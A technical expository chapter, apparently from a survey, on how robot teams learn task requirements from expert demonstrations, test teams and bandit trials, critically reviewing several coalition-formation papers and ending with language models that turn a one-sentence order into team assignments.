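For a new team, the method takes the mean of all the demonstrated totals as the requirement ŷ and looks for the assignment that comes closest to it. If closeness is a weighted sum of squares, the quantity to minimise is

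Σ over tasks m and traits u of W(m,u) × (ŷ(m,u) − y(m,u))².

Unlike the earlier program, this one lets a coalition supply less than the required amount of a trait. A coalition can fall short on payload if that allows a better match on sensing.

In the search example, the mean requirement is 10 units of sensing and 50 kg of payload. Suppose the team can spare either coalition A, with 10 units and 20 kg, or coalition B, with 5 units and 50 kg. A falls short on payload by 0.6 of the requirement, and B falls short on sensing by 0.5. Without weights, B has the lower squared error, 0.25 against 0.36. With weights of 0.81 for sensing and 0.23 for payload, A has the lower error, about 0.08 against 0.20, and A is the right choice if payload is irrelevant.

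However, the published objective uses raw amounts, so units matter here as they did in clustering. With payload in kilograms, A's shortfall of 30 adds 0.23 × 900 = 207 to the error, while B's shortfall of 5 units of sensing adds only about 20. The method therefore picks B, which has half the sensing the search usually gets. The weights cannot offset this, because for coefficients between 0 and 1 the largest possible weight is only about nine times the smallest, whereas recording payload in grams would multiply its squared error by a million. The traits need rescaling first, for example by dividing each total by its mean.

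The program can also save computing time by dropping the traits with the lowest weights. The risk is that a trait with a mistakenly low weight then has no influence. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, address a similar risk when a robot arm learns a person's preferences from demonstrations and instructions. A language model marks parts of the robot's input as irrelevant, and the learned reward is penalised for changing when those parts change. Hwang and colleagues do not delete the marked parts, because a wrong mark would then remove useful information.

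### Tests with simulated experts

Mallampati and Ravichandar first tested the method on simulated teams with three agent types, 15 agents of each type, three traits and three tasks. A simulated expert had a hidden requirement and hidden weights, and chose the assignment that minimised the weighted mismatch. The hidden weights followed four patterns, such as (0, 1, 0), where only one trait matters, and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where the traits are closer in importance. With 1,000 demonstrations, the method recovered the order of the weights every time. Its assignments also had a lower mismatch, measured with the hidden weights, than those of a baseline that treated all traits equally (p-values of about 10⁻⁷ or smaller in all three tasks).

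These results show that the calculation works when experts behave as the method assumes. The simulated expert tries hardest to match the traits with the largest weights, so the totals for those traits stay close to the target and vary least. The simulation cannot show whether real experts choose this way.

The success rate fell with fewer demonstrations, from 95.4 per cent with 800 to 86.3 per cent with 200 and 81.3 per cent with 100. Even the lowest rate is far better than guessing, which puts three distinct weights in the right order one time in six. But few fire services will have even 100 comparable records of the same task, and most will want to rank more than three traits.

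The evidence for the diversity term is much weaker. A second baseline used observed variation but set CVdiv to 0.5 for every trait. The full method had a significantly lower mismatch than this baseline in only one of the three tasks (p = 0.027, 0.057 and 0.231), and even that result would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. In the conference abstract of the same work, *Inferring Implicit Trait Preferences from Demonstrations of Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Teams* (2023), Mallampati and Ravichandar report significant improvements over both baselines for all four patterns of weights, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

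The simulation was a poor test of the term. Every trait has average amounts of 5, 10 and 20 across the agent types, in a different order, with the same pattern of spread around each average. CVdiv is therefore about 0.57 for all three traits, close to the 0.5 in the baseline, and the two versions give similar weights and always rank the traits in the same order. A proper test would need some traits that vary a lot between agents and others that hardly vary.

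### Sorting football players into positions

The other test used player data from the football video game FIFA 20. The tasks were the four positions (goalkeeper, defence, midfield and forward), the agents were players, and the traits were 37 numerical ratings. Mallampati and Ravichandar kept about 3,600 players with overall ratings between 60 and 70. The requirement for each position was the average ratings of the players who held it. The method then divided new teams of 11 into one goalkeeper, four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards, and its score was the share of players it put in their recorded positions.

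Using the weights significantly raised this score. With only the 12 highest-weighted traits, the method matched the accuracy of the baseline that used every trait, in less than half the time. Accepting a loss of less than 5 per cent in accuracy cut the time by 75 per cent.

This is better evidence than the simulation in one respect, because the data do not come from the model being fitted. But it is a limited test of coalition formation, because the demonstrations are individual players with known positions rather than expert-chosen teams, which makes the task close to ordinary classification. A high score means that the method agrees with the recorded positions, and no team was tested in a match. The comparison also does not rule out that 12 traits chosen another way would have done just as well, since many football skills are correlated.

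### Other reasons for consistency

An expert can be consistent out of habit. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same clue to judge how precisely a robot arm handles objects, treating a direction of movement as constrained if successful demonstrations hardly vary along it. Across seven simulated tasks, the method found the right number of constraints in 94 per cent of checks with 30 demonstrations per task. But if every demonstration of placing a can left the label facing the user, that orientation would become a constraint too. Genua and colleagues note that this could help tailor the scores to a user's wishes. In the same way, a fire chief who always sends the same type of rover out of custom would make all of its traits look important.

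A small number of demonstrations can also agree by coincidence. With five demonstrations, Genua and colleagues' method got only 82 per cent of the checks right. *K-VIL* (2022) describes a robot that learned to press the button on a kettle from three videos of a person doing it. The hand positions in the videos happened to line up, so the robot inferred an unnecessary constraint on the position of its own hand. It failed because it could not reach that position. One more demonstration removed the constraint.

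Errors caused by scarcity are harder to correct. A chief who sends all three of their drones to every search leaves a consistent record, even if six would have been better. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet infers that they like flashy packaging and higher prices. In the paper's simulations, the median loss from such errors was zero, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Mallampati and Ravichandar's demonstrations are open to this error because, like those used for clustering, they leave out how many agents were available.

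Demonstrations with different teams would help, but more from the same stations would only repeat the same habits and shortages. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) trains robots to ignore irrelevant features by using cases where a feature changes but the expert's action does not. The operator could also say which traits matter, and some methods learn weights from the operator's stated preferences.

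### Important traits with inconsistent totals

The formula can also give an important trait a low weight. Suppose chiefs want as much sensing as possible and always send every sensor they have. If half of the stations have 4 units and half have 36, CVobs is 0.8, and with a CVdiv of 0.8 the weight of sensing is only 0.30. The method would also aim for the mean of 20 units, so a large station would keep nearly half of its sensors out of the search. Mallampati and Ravichandar acknowledge that their method cannot handle tasks in which a capability should be as high as possible, and call inferring preferences for such tasks an unsolved problem.

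Ordinary minimum requirements cause a similar problem. If a search needs at least 9 units of sensing, a chief with idle rovers may send 27 because the extra rovers are not needed elsewhere. When half of the chiefs send 9 units and half send 27, CVobs is 0.5 and the weight is 0.53, which gives almost no information about whether sensing matters, even though the search requires it. The weight is also 0.53 when half of the chiefs search with three rovers and half with three drones, because the rovers total 9 units of sensing and the drones total 3. Clustering the demonstrations into strategies first, and calculating the weights within each cluster, would solve the problem for rovers and drones but not for surplus, because variation in the totals cannot distinguish a trait the expert ignored from one the expert had plenty of.

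## Estimating requirements from teams that succeeded

An expert's records can show that searches usually got plenty of sensing, but not how little would have been enough. An operator who has a simulator, or can run trials, can find out by testing smaller teams. *Learning Task Requirements and Agent Capabilities for Multi-agent Task Allocation* (Fu, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that estimates requirements from such tests, without an expert. The method tests various teams on each task, keeps the ones that reach an acceptable performance, and fits the highest thresholds that all of these teams meet.

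Suppose the debris task depends only on payload and the only agents are rovers. A single rover fails at the task, while teams of two, three and four succeed. The highest threshold that every successful team meets is two rovers, which is correct. If the operator had tested only teams of three and four, the threshold would be three, and the task would tie up a rover it doesn't need. Testing a single rover as well would not change the estimate, because the method discards failures. But that failure would show that the task needs either two or three rovers, so the next team to test is a team of two.

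### Fitting traits and thresholds together

The clustering method takes each agent's traits as known. Fu and colleagues estimate them too, since a data sheet may list a robot's payload but not how good its arm is at picking up blocks. For each trait u, a linear program chooses an amount q̂(s,u) for every agent type s and a threshold ŷ(m,u) for every task m. It maximises

(mean of ŷ(m,u) over the tasks) + w × (smallest q̂(s,u) among the types that have the trait),

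subject to three conditions:

- for every team that succeeded at task m, the sum of x(m,s) × q̂(s,u) over the agent types is at least ŷ(m,u);
- the amounts q̂(s,u) add up to 1 across the agent types;
- no amount or threshold is negative, and any that the operator has marked as zero stays zero.

The first part of the objective raises each threshold until the weakest successful team just meets it. The second part is meant to stop the program from assigning zero of a trait to a type that has it. Fu and colleagues found that w = 0.25 works in most cases. The second condition fixes the scale, because doubling every amount and every threshold would leave the same teams qualified. The results are therefore in relative units rather than physical units such as kilograms.

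Suppose a survey task needs 9 units of sensing and nothing else. A rover has 3 units and a drone has 1, but the operator knows none of these numbers. In tests, three rovers succeed, and so do two rovers with three drones. The program gives rovers 0.75, drones 0.25 and the task a threshold of 2.25, which are the true values divided by four. If the two successful teams had been three rovers alone and three rovers with three drones, the program would have given drones a value of 0, because no test showed that drones could replace a rover.

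A successful team must have met every threshold, so each success gives one inequality per trait, involving only that trait. The problem therefore splits into a separate small program for each trait. A failure shows only that the team missed at least one threshold, not which one. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) shows that if the method must fit failures as well, a linear program can still learn agents' weights and tasks' thresholds together when each task has a single threshold. If a team has to meet two or more thresholds at once, the problem is then NP-hard.

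If the traits are known, discarding failures does no harm. The fitted threshold for each trait is the smallest total among the successful teams. It can't be lower than the true threshold, so a team below the true threshold can't meet it. This isn't guaranteed when the program also estimates the traits.

### What the operator still has to know

Fu and colleagues assume that the operator knows which agents have which traits and which tasks need them, but not the amounts. This assumption matters because the programs for two traits use the same successful teams and differ only in which entries are marked as zero, so two traits with the same zeros have the same program.

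Suppose a task needs 9 units of sensing and 9 of mobility, rovers have 3 and 1, and drones have 1 and 3. Both types have both traits, so there are no zeros to mark. Even if the operator tests every possible team, the program assigns rovers and drones equal amounts for both traits, which implies that any five agents are enough. Five rovers would therefore qualify, although they have only 5 of the 9 units of mobility needed.

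Marking too many entries as zero is riskier than marking too few. If the operator wrongly lists payload as a requirement for a search, one successful search by drones that carry nothing lowers its threshold to zero. But if payload is wrongly marked as irrelevant to the debris task, its threshold stays at zero regardless of the test results. The method therefore suits an operator who knows which traits matter but not how much of each the task needs.

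### Accuracy on generated data

Fu and colleagues first tested the program on eight generated problems with 8 to 40 tasks, 8 to 32 traits and six agent types. With zero to five agents of each type, a task can have up to 6⁶ = 46,656 possible teams. The program fitted its estimates to at most 200 randomly chosen teams per task and then misjudged about 0.5 to 2 per cent of all possible teams. When 10 per cent of the zero and non-zero markings were wrong, the error rose to 2 to 6 per cent. The largest problem took 12 seconds on a laptop.

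The computer determined which teams succeeded by applying randomly drawn traits and thresholds, so the data fit the model's assumptions exactly. The results show that the program can recover thresholds when they exist, but they don't show whether real tasks have them. Fitting every possible team reduced the error only slightly, which suggests that most of the remaining error comes from the program rather than from too few tests.

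A low error over all teams can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the debris needs two rovers and the operator has 50. A fitted threshold of one misjudges only one of the 50 possible team sizes, an error of 2 per cent. But an allocation method that uses as few agents as possible will choose that size, so every team it sends will fail.

### The Gazebo study

The second test used Gazebo, a robot simulator, with five types of robot and teams of up to four. The robots had sensing ranges of 1 or 1.5 metres. Two types had arms, and only one of those could lift heavy blocks. Each team attempted its task five times, with the blocks in different places, and counted as successful if it finished within a time limit in at least four attempts.

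| Task | Possible teams | Teams tested | Time limit (s) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore an area | 125 | 20 | 190 | 0 |
| Pick up four light blocks | 14 | 14 | 110 | 0 |
| Pick up two light and two heavy blocks | 10 | 10 | 130 | 0 |
| Pick up four heavy blocks | 4 | 4 | 140 | 0 |
| Find a light block and pick it up | 91 | 25 | 90 | 4 |

The learned values are plausible. For exploring, the robots with the longer range count twice as much as the others, and picking up four heavy blocks takes three of the robots that can lift them. But the figure of three depends on the 140-second limit. The slowest recorded time for that task was 203 seconds, so a smaller team could presumably finish the job if given longer. The operator no longer has to specify how many robots a task needs but still has to set the time limit.

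Fu and colleagues report that the learned values stay similar if the time limit moves by more than 50 in either direction, but they do not give a unit. This is hard to believe for the find-and-pick task, where times ranged from 44 to 111 seconds. Almost no team would succeed at the lower limit and every team would succeed at the higher one, whether the shift is in seconds or per cent.

The errors in the table appear to come from the same teams that the program fitted. For the three block-picking tasks, the researchers tested every possible team, which left none to hold out, and 4 per cent of 25 is exactly one team. They report nothing about the other 105 exploration teams or the other 66 find-and-pick teams. Since the program guarantees that every successful team it fits will qualify, the one block-picking error must be a team that failed in the tests but meets the learned requirement.

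The zeros still carry some information. The fitting doesn't use failed teams, so rejecting them correctly is a modest achievement. But the failures did influence the model, because the researchers gave the find-and-pick task its own copies of two traits partly because this lowered the error. The copies also have a drawback, since tests on one task help to estimate the agents' abilities for another only when the tasks share a trait.

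The closest thing to an independent check was a single plan for all five tasks in a larger outdoor area, where every team met its time limit. Nobody tried smaller teams, so the check could not have shown that a threshold was set too high. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which covers 260 configurations of language-model agents, tested its fitted model on held-out cases. The model picked the best way of organising the agents in 87 per cent of them, but predicting actual success rates in an unfamiliar domain was much harder.

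### The weakest success or the average demonstration

When experts send more than a task needs, the smallest total among successful coalitions is a better estimate of the requirement than the cluster mean. The four chiefs' debris coalitions averaged 45 kg of payload, but the smallest total was 40 kg, which is all the task needs. If the records are accurate and the task has a single requirement, further successes can only bring the smallest total closer to the true need, while the mean stays too high as long as experts keep sending more than necessary.

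Errors in the records reverse the comparison between the mean and the smallest total. In the earlier example, a failed 20 kg coalition recorded as a success lowered the mean to 33 kg, but it lowers the smallest total to 20 kg. Luck can have the same effect. A team that beats the time limit in 60 per cent of its runs has about a one in three chance of doing so in at least four runs out of five. The more such teams the operator tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck and sets the threshold too low. Since only the weakest successes set the threshold, the operator can guard against these mistakes by rerunning only those few teams.

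Neither rule works for a task that has two strategies, such as the search. The mean of the totals for three rovers, (9, 3), and three drones, (3, 9), is (6, 6), which satisfies neither strategy. The smallest total for each trait is 3, and one rover with one drone meets that requirement despite being far too small a team. Estimating the traits as well would not help, because a team of two rovers and one drone lies on a straight line between the two successful teams. It therefore meets any linear threshold that both of them meet, but it still fails the search. Clustering the successes first and taking the smallest totals within each cluster would recover both strategies.

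### Traits that do not add up

The program can only fit requirements on the sum of the members' amounts of each trait. Since no agent's amount can be negative, adding agents to a qualifying team never disqualifies it, even if a slow newcomer holds everyone back. Fu and colleagues give speed as an example of a trait that is not additive, and leave such traits to future work. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024) treats lifting force as additive but says that most capabilities are not, and that in those a team can do no more than its best member.

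More recent methods fill only part of this gap. Park and colleagues let each task use either a sum or a minimum, but the operator must supply the thresholds. Liu and colleagues learn from test results and drop the threshold, but they still predict performance from summed traits, so their method can rate two fast robots and ten slow ones as equally quick. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem how a model can identify which combinations of capabilities make a task feasible.

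Balcan and colleagues show that an algorithm can efficiently learn how agents combine in a simpler setting, where a coalition's value is the sum of a weight for each pair of its members. But the algorithm needs a measured value for each coalition tested, not just a pass or a fail, and thirty agents have 435 pairwise weights to learn.

For language-model agents, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, fit a rule for how many independent agents a team of N is worth:

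N_eff = N ÷ (1 + c(N − 1)N^−β).

When all the agents debated a set of hard multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and β was about 0. Five agents were then equivalent to 1.14 independent ones, and thirty were equivalent to 1.17. Tests of teams of at most five predicted the values for teams of up to thirty with a mean relative error of no more than 12 per cent.

This rule describes how varied the agents' answers are, but the team's success also depends on how the operator combines them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows this with school mathematics problems. A single agent was right 34.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of thirty independent agents was right 54.4 per cent of the time. Taking the most common of the thirty answers captured almost none of that gain. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise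 their own raised accuracy by 26.6 percentage points in teams of thirty and by 26.5 points in teams of two.

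## Learning by sending out coalitions and measuring the results

Fu and colleagues chose their test teams before they had any results, and they recorded only a pass or a fail for each test. A system that forms coalitions repeatedly can use the result of each mission to choose the next coalition, and it can also learn from how well a coalition did. If one rover clears a fifth of the debris in an hour and two rovers clear half, the operator has some idea of what a third would add, even though neither coalition finished.

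Choosing coalitions this way is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler who does not know what each machine pays must divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. Here, each coalition is a machine and each mission is a play. Sending the coalition that has done best so far is called exploitation, and trying a different one is called exploration.

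### Several tasks, one team

Singh, Srikanthan and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Constrained Optimization of Unknown Rewards for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, call their version of the problem COCOA, short for "concurrent constrained online optimization of allocation". Each task m returns a noisy score,

r(m) = f_m(y(m)) + noise,

where y(m) is the coalition's total traits and f_m is an unknown function, the task's trait-reward map. The aim is to maximise the sum of the scores in as few missions as possible. Like a trait requirement, the function carries over to new teams.

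The tasks all run at the same time, so the system can't try out a search coalition without also deciding which robots move the debris. A robot also can't be split between tasks, so if a rover joins the search because of its sensors, its payload capacity isn't available for moving debris.

### How CMTAB chooses the next trial

Singh and colleagues propose CMTAB (Concurrent Multi-Task Adaptive Bandits), an algorithm that fits a Gaussian process to each task. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a score for any set of trait totals and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. It assumes that similar totals earn similar scores.

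Suppose the model starts with a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and the only debris mission so far used 40 kg of payload and scored 0.8. If the correlation between the scores at 40 and 45 kg is 0.9, then, ignoring noise, the predicted score at 45 kg is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. At 100 kg, where the correlation might be only 0.1, the predicted score is 0.08 and the standard deviation is still almost 1.

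CMTAB picks a trial by adding β times the standard deviation to each option's mean and favouring the highest total. Suppose option A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and option B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.70, so the system tries B although A has the better estimate. With β = 0.5, A scores higher, at 0.625 to B's 0.60. If the system tries B and B then performs poorly, both its mean and its uncertainty fall, and the system goes back to A.

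An option in CMTAB is a set of trait totals, one for each trait in each task. With d levels per trait, U traits and M tasks, there are up to d^(U×M) options. Five levels, three traits and three tasks give 5⁹, or about two million, and a fourth trait raises that to about 244 million. The count grows with the number of traits and tasks but not with the number of robots, and Singh and colleagues leave the problem of this growth to future work.

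CMTAB therefore starts with a coarse grid and samples more finely around the options it chooses most often. Each option Y has a radius

γ(Y) = √(2 log N ÷ (n(Y) + 1)),

where N is the planned number of trials and n(Y) is how often the system has chosen Y. CMTAB averages the optimistic score over several points within the radius, adds M × γ(Y) as a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and picks the highest result. Each time it chooses an option, the radius shrinks and the sample points move closer together.

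The constants in this formula are puzzling because the radius starts out larger than the full range of a trait, which Singh and colleagues scale from 0 to 1. With 400 trials, the radius is 3.46 for an untried option and 2.45 after one trial. An option would need eleven trials before its radius fell below 1, so the finer sampling would hardly begin unless the software rescales the radius.

### From chosen traits to an actual coalition

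The chosen option is a list of trait totals, so CMTAB then has to find robots that match it. It does this the same way the clustering method did, dropping the "at least" condition if the team cannot meet it.

If the target is far from anything the team can form, the system may learn very little. Liu and colleagues, who developed the approach further, tested a version that picks any promising trait totals and then sends the nearest available coalition. Suppose three robots carry 5, 10 and 15 pounds and the system picks a target of 100. The nearest coalition is the whole team, which carries 30 pounds. A test at 30 pounds reveals little about 100, so 100 remains uncertain and promising, and the system picks it again. In a small simulation with three robots and one trait, this version had learned almost nothing after 45 trials.

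The other versions that Liu and colleagues tested restrict the targets, and all of them learned. One keeps each target within the team's total for each trait, much as CMTAB does. The best version considers only coalitions that the team can form, but it has to check all of them, which took almost six seconds per choice with 15 robots. That delay is long for a quick simulation but hardly matters when each trial is an hour of real work. If the time doubles with each added robot, a choice with 20 robots would still take only about three minutes.

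### What the simulations show

Singh and colleagues compared CMTAB with three simpler methods on six randomly generated teams. The comparison used three tasks, three traits and four robot types with one to ten robots each. Every method had 400 trials.

| Method | Best reward found (% of the best possible) |
|---|---|
| CMTAB | 95.5 |
| Finer sampling, but choosing for each task separately | 77 |
| Random choice of trait totals | 68 |
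| Fixed grid of trait totals | 29 |

This is a good result for so few trials, because a team with ten robots of each type can divide them among three tasks in about 19 million ways, even if every robot must be assigned to a task.

However, the percentages describe the best of the 400 trials, judged by the true reward without noise. An operator would have only the noisy scores and could not be sure which trial was best. The researchers also drew the hidden reward functions from Gaussian processes, the same kind of model that CMTAB fits. Rewards in real tasks can have sharp steps. A coalition with 39 kg of payload cannot lift a beam that takes 40 kg, and a model that predicts similar scores for similar totals will blur that step.

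The second experiment used a simulator of the Robotarium, the robot testbed from the clustering study. One team had to fight a fire, remove debris and cover an area with its sensors, and the simulator scored each coalition. CMTAB clearly beat random choice and the fixed grid, but only marginally beat the version that chooses for each task separately. CMTAB and that version each reached about 96 per cent of their own best result within 100 trials. The evidence for choosing all the coalitions together, COCOA's main idea, therefore comes mostly from the generated functions.

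### A head start from past missions

If the operator has records of earlier missions with scores, CMTAB can use them before the first trial. It calculates the trait totals of each past coalition and fits the Gaussian processes to those totals and scores.

Poor missions are useful here, whereas they distort a requirement inferred from unscored demonstrations. If a coalition with 20 kg of payload scored 0.1 on the debris and one with 60 kg scored 0.9, the system can start near 60 kg and skip 20 kg. But the records need a separate score for each task. A combined score of 1.0 could mean that the search and the debris removal both went moderately well, or that one was perfect and the other failed completely. The paper's formal definition of the data lists only the combined score, although the fitting step uses one score per task.

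Srikanthan tried an earlier form of this idea in the 2021 thesis. On two simulated tasks and 100 test teams, learning from both past missions and new trials led to better performance than learning from either alone. But the method finds only the single best requirement for each task, and a team may not have the resources to meet all of these requirements at once. For example, the best search coalition and the best debris coalition may both need all the rovers.

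### Learning about partners instead of tasks

CMTAB assumes that the operator knows what each robot can do but has to learn what the tasks reward. *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) instead assumes that the agents know how likely a coalition with given abilities is to succeed, but don't know one another's abilities. In each round the agents negotiate who will work together, what each coalition will do and how its members will share the reward. They then do the work, see only their own coalition's result and update their beliefs.

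In one example, a skilled carpenter is unsure how good an electrician is. An ambitious building project pays 1,000 if it succeeds and a moderate one pays 500.

| The electrician is | Carpenter's belief | Chance an ambitious project succeeds | Chance a moderate project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The ambitious project has an expected reward of 540 and the moderate one 415, so the pair try the ambitious project, and it fails. The chance of failure was 0.2 with a good electrician, 0.6 with a medium one and 0.9 with a bad one. Multiplying each chance by the prior belief gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum gives new beliefs of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. With this electrician, the expected reward is now about 370 for an ambitious project and about 391 for a moderate one.

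Suppose the carpenter could instead work with another electrician whom everyone knows to be medium. Either project with that partner is worth 400, so a carpenter who thinks only of the next project will switch. But there is a 22 per cent chance that the first electrician is good, which would make an ambitious project worth 800, or 400 more than working with the medium electrician. The chance of discovering this is worth about 0.22 × 400 ≈ 87. Adding it to 370 gives 457, which is more than 400, so the carpenter should try the first electrician again.

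Chalkiadakis and Boutilier call this extra amount the value of perfect information. It is only an approximation. One project will not fully reveal how good the electrician is, so the amount may be too high. But the calculation also counts the benefit for only one later project, although the carpenter could work with a good partner for years.

### When coalitions are stable

Agents who keep their own earnings may leave a coalition for a better one. The Bayesian core is the set of agreements that are stable given what the agents believe. Under its weaker definition, the core includes an agreement unless the members of some group all expect to earn more by leaving to work together. The core may be empty, which means that some group has a reason to leave under any agreement.

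An agreement that is stable under mistaken beliefs can still produce poor results. A carpenter and an electrician who underestimate each other may never work together, and their current agreements will look stable. In an experiment with five agents, those that used the value of information to guide exploration earned more than a group that kept an agreement in the core of its initial beliefs. This kind of stability matters much less if one operator owns all the robots, because the robots have no earnings to protect.

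### The experiments on repeated coalitions

In the main experiments, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier simulated designers, programmers and engineers who form companies and bid for software projects. The agents knew one another's roles but not their skill levels. Each setting had 30 runs of 500 rounds.

With ten agents and lengthy negotiation, agents that used the value of information earned 74 to 77 per cent as much in the last 50 rounds as agents that knew everyone's skills. The percentage depended on their initial beliefs. Agents that considered only the next project earned 58 to 62 per cent, and agents that treated their most likely guess about each colleague as certain earned 55 to 70 per cent.

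The results with five agents are less favourable to using the value of information. When all skill levels initially seemed equally likely, agents that trusted their best guess earned 92 per cent of the full-knowledge amount, and those that used the value of information earned 50 per cent. When initial beliefs were misleading, the best-guess agents earned 41 per cent and the others 46 per cent. Using the value of information therefore helps most when there are many possible partners or when initial beliefs are wrong.

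The successful agents learned little about most of their colleagues. In one of the ten-agent settings, the agent ended up assigning a probability above 50% to the colleague's true skill level in only 8 of the 90 agent-colleague pairings. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, explain that agents may choose not to learn about a partner if they would lose more by learning than they would gain. The same is true of task requirements. If three rovers are standing idle anyway, the operator has no reason to find out whether two could have moved the debris.

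Another experiment tested whether what agents learn about their partners helps with a new task. Five simulated outlaws committed petty crimes for 400 rounds, then had 100 rounds in which the right three could team up to rob a train. Those that used the value of information earned the most in both phases, so knowledge of partners can carry over to a new task. CMTAB's maps instead store what the system learned about a task, which remains available when the partners change.

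### A failed mission has several possible causes

Suppose two rovers, each rated at 20 kg, fail to move debris that the operator believes weighs 40 kg. The debris may be heavier than expected, or a rover may be weaker than its rating. If the operator thought the first problem twice as likely as the second, and either would have made failure certain, the failure makes both more likely but does not change that ratio. To tell them apart, the operator has to change something, for example by giving the same rovers a load of known weight or sending different rovers to the debris.

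Both methods assume what causes a failure. CMTAB assumes the data sheet is correct and attributes the failure to the task. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier treat the chances of success as known, so their agents attribute the failure to their partners. They note that the model could also include uncertainty about the task, but they left it out to focus on learning about partners.

Attributing a failure to the wrong cause may do no harm while the same robots keep doing the same task. If the rovers lift only 15 kg each, CMTAB will correctly learn to send three, but it will record that the task needed 60 kg of payload. That overstates the requirement for a new team, just as an expert's surplus does.

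A coalition may also fail because of bad luck. In *Learning to Coordinate Under Threshold Rewards*, Ledford and Regli (2025) study agents that have to find out how many of them a task needs, when even a large enough coalition sometimes fails and some tasks never give a reward. Their algorithm raises its estimate of how many agents are needed only after several failures in a row. A large enough coalition that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of failing three times in a row. If it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, that chance rises to about 22 per cent.

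In a simulation with three agents and five tasks, this algorithm did almost as well as one given complete information about the tasks. But the simulation provides little evidence that it can find the right number of agents for a task, because the algorithm starts by assuming that every task needs all three, and this happens to be true of the most rewarding task.

More records of the same kind do not always help. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) proves this for the related problem of finding stable coalitions from past data that omits what each agent gained. The proof uses two three-agent games that have different stable solutions but cannot be told apart from the records, so every algorithm gets at least one of them wrong, however large the dataset.

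### What exploration costs

In a real deployment, the trial coalition is also doing the work, so learning can lower performance on real missions, whereas a failed trial in a simulator wastes only computing time. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the gap between the best possible score and the actual score, added up over all missions. CMTAB had the lowest regret of the four methods on the generated problems, but Singh and colleagues have not proved an upper bound on its regret.

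Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the work will last. Suppose the usual coalition clears nine loads of debris a day, the best one would clear ten, and experimental ones clear six on average. Over twenty days of experiments, the operator clears 60 fewer loads than the usual coalition would have. If the experiments reveal the best coalition, the operator gains one load a day by using it and makes up the loss after 60 more days. Such experiments make sense for a warehouse but not for a rescue that will be over in a week.

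The number of trials is a serious obstacle for emergency work. At one mission a week, 400 trials would take almost eight years, and even 100 would take about two. CMTAB also assumes that each task's reward function stays the same, but every collapsed building is different. And because it maximises the sum of the scores without setting a minimum for any single task, it may try an allocation that sacrifices the search to put out the fire faster.

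The software-company experiments show the same tension between learning and earning. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier discount rewards by 1.5 per cent per round, so a reward in round 100 counts for 22 per cent of the same reward at the start. Agents that made a single proposal per round explored more than agents that negotiated at length. With five agents, equal initial beliefs and the value of information, the single-proposal agents were earning slightly more per round by the end, 1,611 against 1,503. But over the whole run, agents that negotiated at length earned two to four times as much in most settings.

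An operator can avoid most of these problems by exploring in a simulator, as Liu and colleagues do. A simulator can show how many rovers it takes to move a 40 kg pile, but if nobody knows what the real pile weighs, the person who builds the simulator has to guess.

### Who supplies the score

All of these methods need a numerical score for each mission. In the experiments, this score came from a generated function, a simulator or a table of rewards that every agent knew, never from an operator.

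Some tasks have a natural measure, such as kilograms of debris moved per hour. A search is harder to score, because a coalition that finds no survivors may have missed them, or there may have been none to find. The scores also have to share a scale, because CMTAB adds them together. If the fire task is scored out of 100 and the debris task out of 1, almost any improvement in firefighting will outweigh a complete failure to move the debris.

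An operator who cannot say how much sensing a search needs must therefore still decide what counts as a good search and how much it matters compared with the other tasks. If the score leaves out part of what the operator wants, the system will learn the wrong thing. Scoring by hand would also be a lot of work, since 400 trials with three tasks each require 1,200 judgements.

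## Turning a vague written instruction into a team

Demonstrations, test results and trial missions take time to collect, and in an emergency the operator may have time only for a one-sentence order. A language model can turn that sentence into a team within minutes. It splits the request into subtasks, lists the abilities each subtask needs, matches those abilities to the available agents and writes an assignment for each agent. If the order leaves something out, the model fills the gap with whatever its training text makes likely.

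### Where the guesses enter

Suppose a city official orders a team to "check the flooded district". The team has three drones with cameras, two rovers and a boat that can measure water depth.

| Step | What the model might write | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Split the request | Look for people on roofs; measure the water in the main streets | That "check" means finding people, not inspecting the flood wall |
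| List the abilities | Flight and a camera; a depth sensor | That an ordinary camera will do, although it can't find people indoors or in the dark |
| Match the agents | Two drones for the roofs; the boat for the streets | That two drones can cover the district before nightfall |
| Write the assignments | "Photograph every roof north of the canal and report anyone you see" | That the flooding stops at the canal |

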